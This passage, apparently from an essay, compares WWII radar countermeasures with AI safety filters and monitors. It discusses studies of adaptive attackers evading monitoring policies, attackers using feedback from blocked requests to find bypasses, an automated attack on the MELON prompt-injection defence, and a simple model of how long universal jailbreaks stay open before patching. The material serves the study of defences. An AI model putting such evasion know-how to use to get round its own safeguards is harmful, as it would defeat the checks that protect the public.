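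Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. In one comparison, an attacker with a fixed plan succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one that learned by seeing which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time.

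The two studies are compatible because they assume different attackers. Brown and colleagues' attacks left similarities that the monitor could find, while Sun and colleagues matched each piece of an attack with harmless requests for the same thing. Sun and colleagues' result also depends on attackers getting new identities that the company can't link. They suggest linking identities more reliably or making new ones harder to get, which would give account behaviour some of the strength of the Doppler test. But air resistance slows every strip of foil, whereas a company has to decide how difficult to make opening an account, and each obstacle also affects honest customers.

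### Captured radars and live queries

The Würzburg's add-ons had been in service for about nine months before prisoners described them to the Allies, although listening flights let the Allies chart the radar's frequencies every week. Someone testing an AI service learns within seconds whether a request got past its safety filters, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this feedback is often sufficient to find a way around them.

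Anthropic can also learn from the queries attackers use to probe Claude. When the British tested a captured Würzburg at Farnborough, the Germans had no way of knowing what the British tried. A person who probes Claude leaves a record of every attempt, including the failures. Anthropic can search 30 days of traffic for attacks spread over many requests, but an attacker who works over a longer period could outlast most of the records. Attackers can also practise on a similar open model first, although what works on one model may fail on another.

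### Kerckhoffs's principle and temporary secrecy

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, translate part of the rule as "the system must not require secrecy". Security engineers now widely apply the rule by assuming that an attacker knows how a defence works.

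The principle suits ciphers because they concentrate the secret in a key, which users can replace quickly if an enemy steals it. The Würzburg radar had no such key, and neither does a classifier. If attackers learn which disguises a classifier misses, the company has to retrain it.

Past experience mostly supports Kerckhoffs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes earlier machine-learning defences that relied on obscurity and proved ineffective. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) reports a long-held view among security specialists that openness leads to better practices and faster fixes.

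Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped one defence, MELON, which runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task and compares the model's actions in the two runs. Their automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and still succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about it.

AI may further reduce the value of secrecy. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues studied defences against Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip to change data stored nearby. Chip makers keep some of these defences secret. The researchers gave AI agents different amounts of information about seven deliberately weak defences and concluded that agents are eroding the benefit of secrecy.

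The case for temporary secrecy is that a delay can be valuable even if the secret eventually gets out. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* calls claims for security by obscurity "utterly bogus" but accepts that secrecy may help in the short term. Nine months was a long time in the air war over Germany, and an AI filter may need to work only until the company replaces it. Anthropic made a similar argument for the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

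A company can test a filter with experts who know everything about it, as OpenAI did with UK AISI, and still keep the exact thresholds private. If the filter is secure only while those details stay secret, the tests should reveal that.

Randomness can provide something closer to a replaceable key. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists it among the game theory strategies that developers could borrow. Some radars randomise the phase of their pulses, and a filter could similarly vary its threshold slightly so that an attacker would learn less from one successful request. But an attacker who can repeat a request many times can average out the variation.

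### A simple model of exposure

The speed of patching matters as well as its quality. As an illustration, suppose that a company takes *L* days to fix each bypass and that attackers find the next one *B* days after the fix. The share of time during which a bypass works is

exposed share = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

| Days to fix (*L*) | Days until the next bypass (*B*) | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 50% |
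| 2 | 18 | 10% |
| 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |

The 18-day figure for the fix comes from the time between the government's order on Fable 5 and the lifting of the controls. The other numbers are invented. Fable 5 was switched off for nearly all of those 18 days, so its users could not have exploited the bypass while it was off.

The share of time the filter is exposed depends only on the ratio of *B* to *L*. For Anthropic to meet its 2025 forecast of a public universal jailbreak on at most one day in every five to ten, fixes would have to last four to nine times as long as they take to make, or 8 to 18 days for a two-day fix. An expert who needed only seven hours to bypass each two-day fix, and started right after it was made, would keep the filter exposed about 87% of the time.

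For the Würzburg there was no protected period at all. Carpet was already flying in October 1943, before Würzlaus was in large-scale use.

The model leaves out bypasses that attackers keep private. If someone secretly uses one for 60 days before the company discovers it, and the fix takes two days, the filter is exposed for 62 days, though public reports would show only the last two. If the next bypass comes 18 days after the fix, the filter is exposed 78% of the time instead of 10%.

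The model also assumes that attackers wait for each fix before finding another bypass. If new bypasses instead appeared at random, on average every 18 days, at least one would be open 63% of the time with 18-day fixes and 11% of the time with two-day fixes. The model leaves out partial bypasses, differences in skill and the harmless requests that each patch blocks.

Most importantly, it treats every exposed day as equally dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers how long an attacker needs. Its imaginary company updates its filters every 24 hours, pays for reports of jailbreaks, checks identities and bans suspicious users. If a serious weakness remains, the company has a month to fix it or restrict access. In the paper's simulation, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak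 appeared, because beginners needed time to turn the model's help into a weapon.

By that reasoning, a month of exposure can be tolerable. The three-month figure depends on example values that Clymer and colleagues chose, and they say their argument breaks down for harms that need only a few requests or a few days. Two filters that are exposed for the same share of the time can therefore carry different risks, because a project that needs five days of uninterrupted help fits into an 18-day gap but not a two-day one. A patient attacker could still save the results and continue during the next gap, but if the filter is exposed 10% of the time, 90 days of work would take about 900 days.

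### Open-weight models and verified users

All of this assumes that the company can eventually close a bypass, which it can't do for an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters so that anyone can run it, and whoever runs it decides whether to use a filter. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies, so *L* has no end and the exposed share stays at 100%. Radar has no good equivalent. The Allies learned a lot from captured Würzburgs, but the Germans could still modify the thousands of sets they had left.

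A filter on a company's own service stays useful as long as open models can't do the same dangerous work. Anthropic therefore also uses classifiers to block distillation, in which someone trains a new model on Claude's answers. It warns that others could release the resulting models without suitable safeguards. Once a dangerous ability is freely available, defenders can only make attacks less likely to succeed or less harmful. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.

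Limiting access to verified users also has little in common with chaff rejection. With Mythos 5, Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for approved organisations. A planned programme for biologists would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

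Verifying security testers resembles using a friend-or-foe transponder, a radio on an aircraft that answers a coded question from a radar. The correct answer identifies the aircraft as friendly, so the radar doesn't have to work that out from the echo. Similarly, a company that has verified a tester doesn't have to guess the tester's intent from the wording of a request. Verification also fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than a filter does, because everyone can know how the system works, and replacing a stolen password or transponder code doesn't require a redesign.

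Verification needs to be in place before a crisis. In June, Anthropic had to cut off every Fable 5 user because it could not check their nationality. Even a verified user can misuse the model or have their account stolen.

A missing transponder reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the aircraft may be a neutral airliner. Similarly, most people who use an AI model have no special credentials but mean no harm, so the company still has to judge their requests with a filter.
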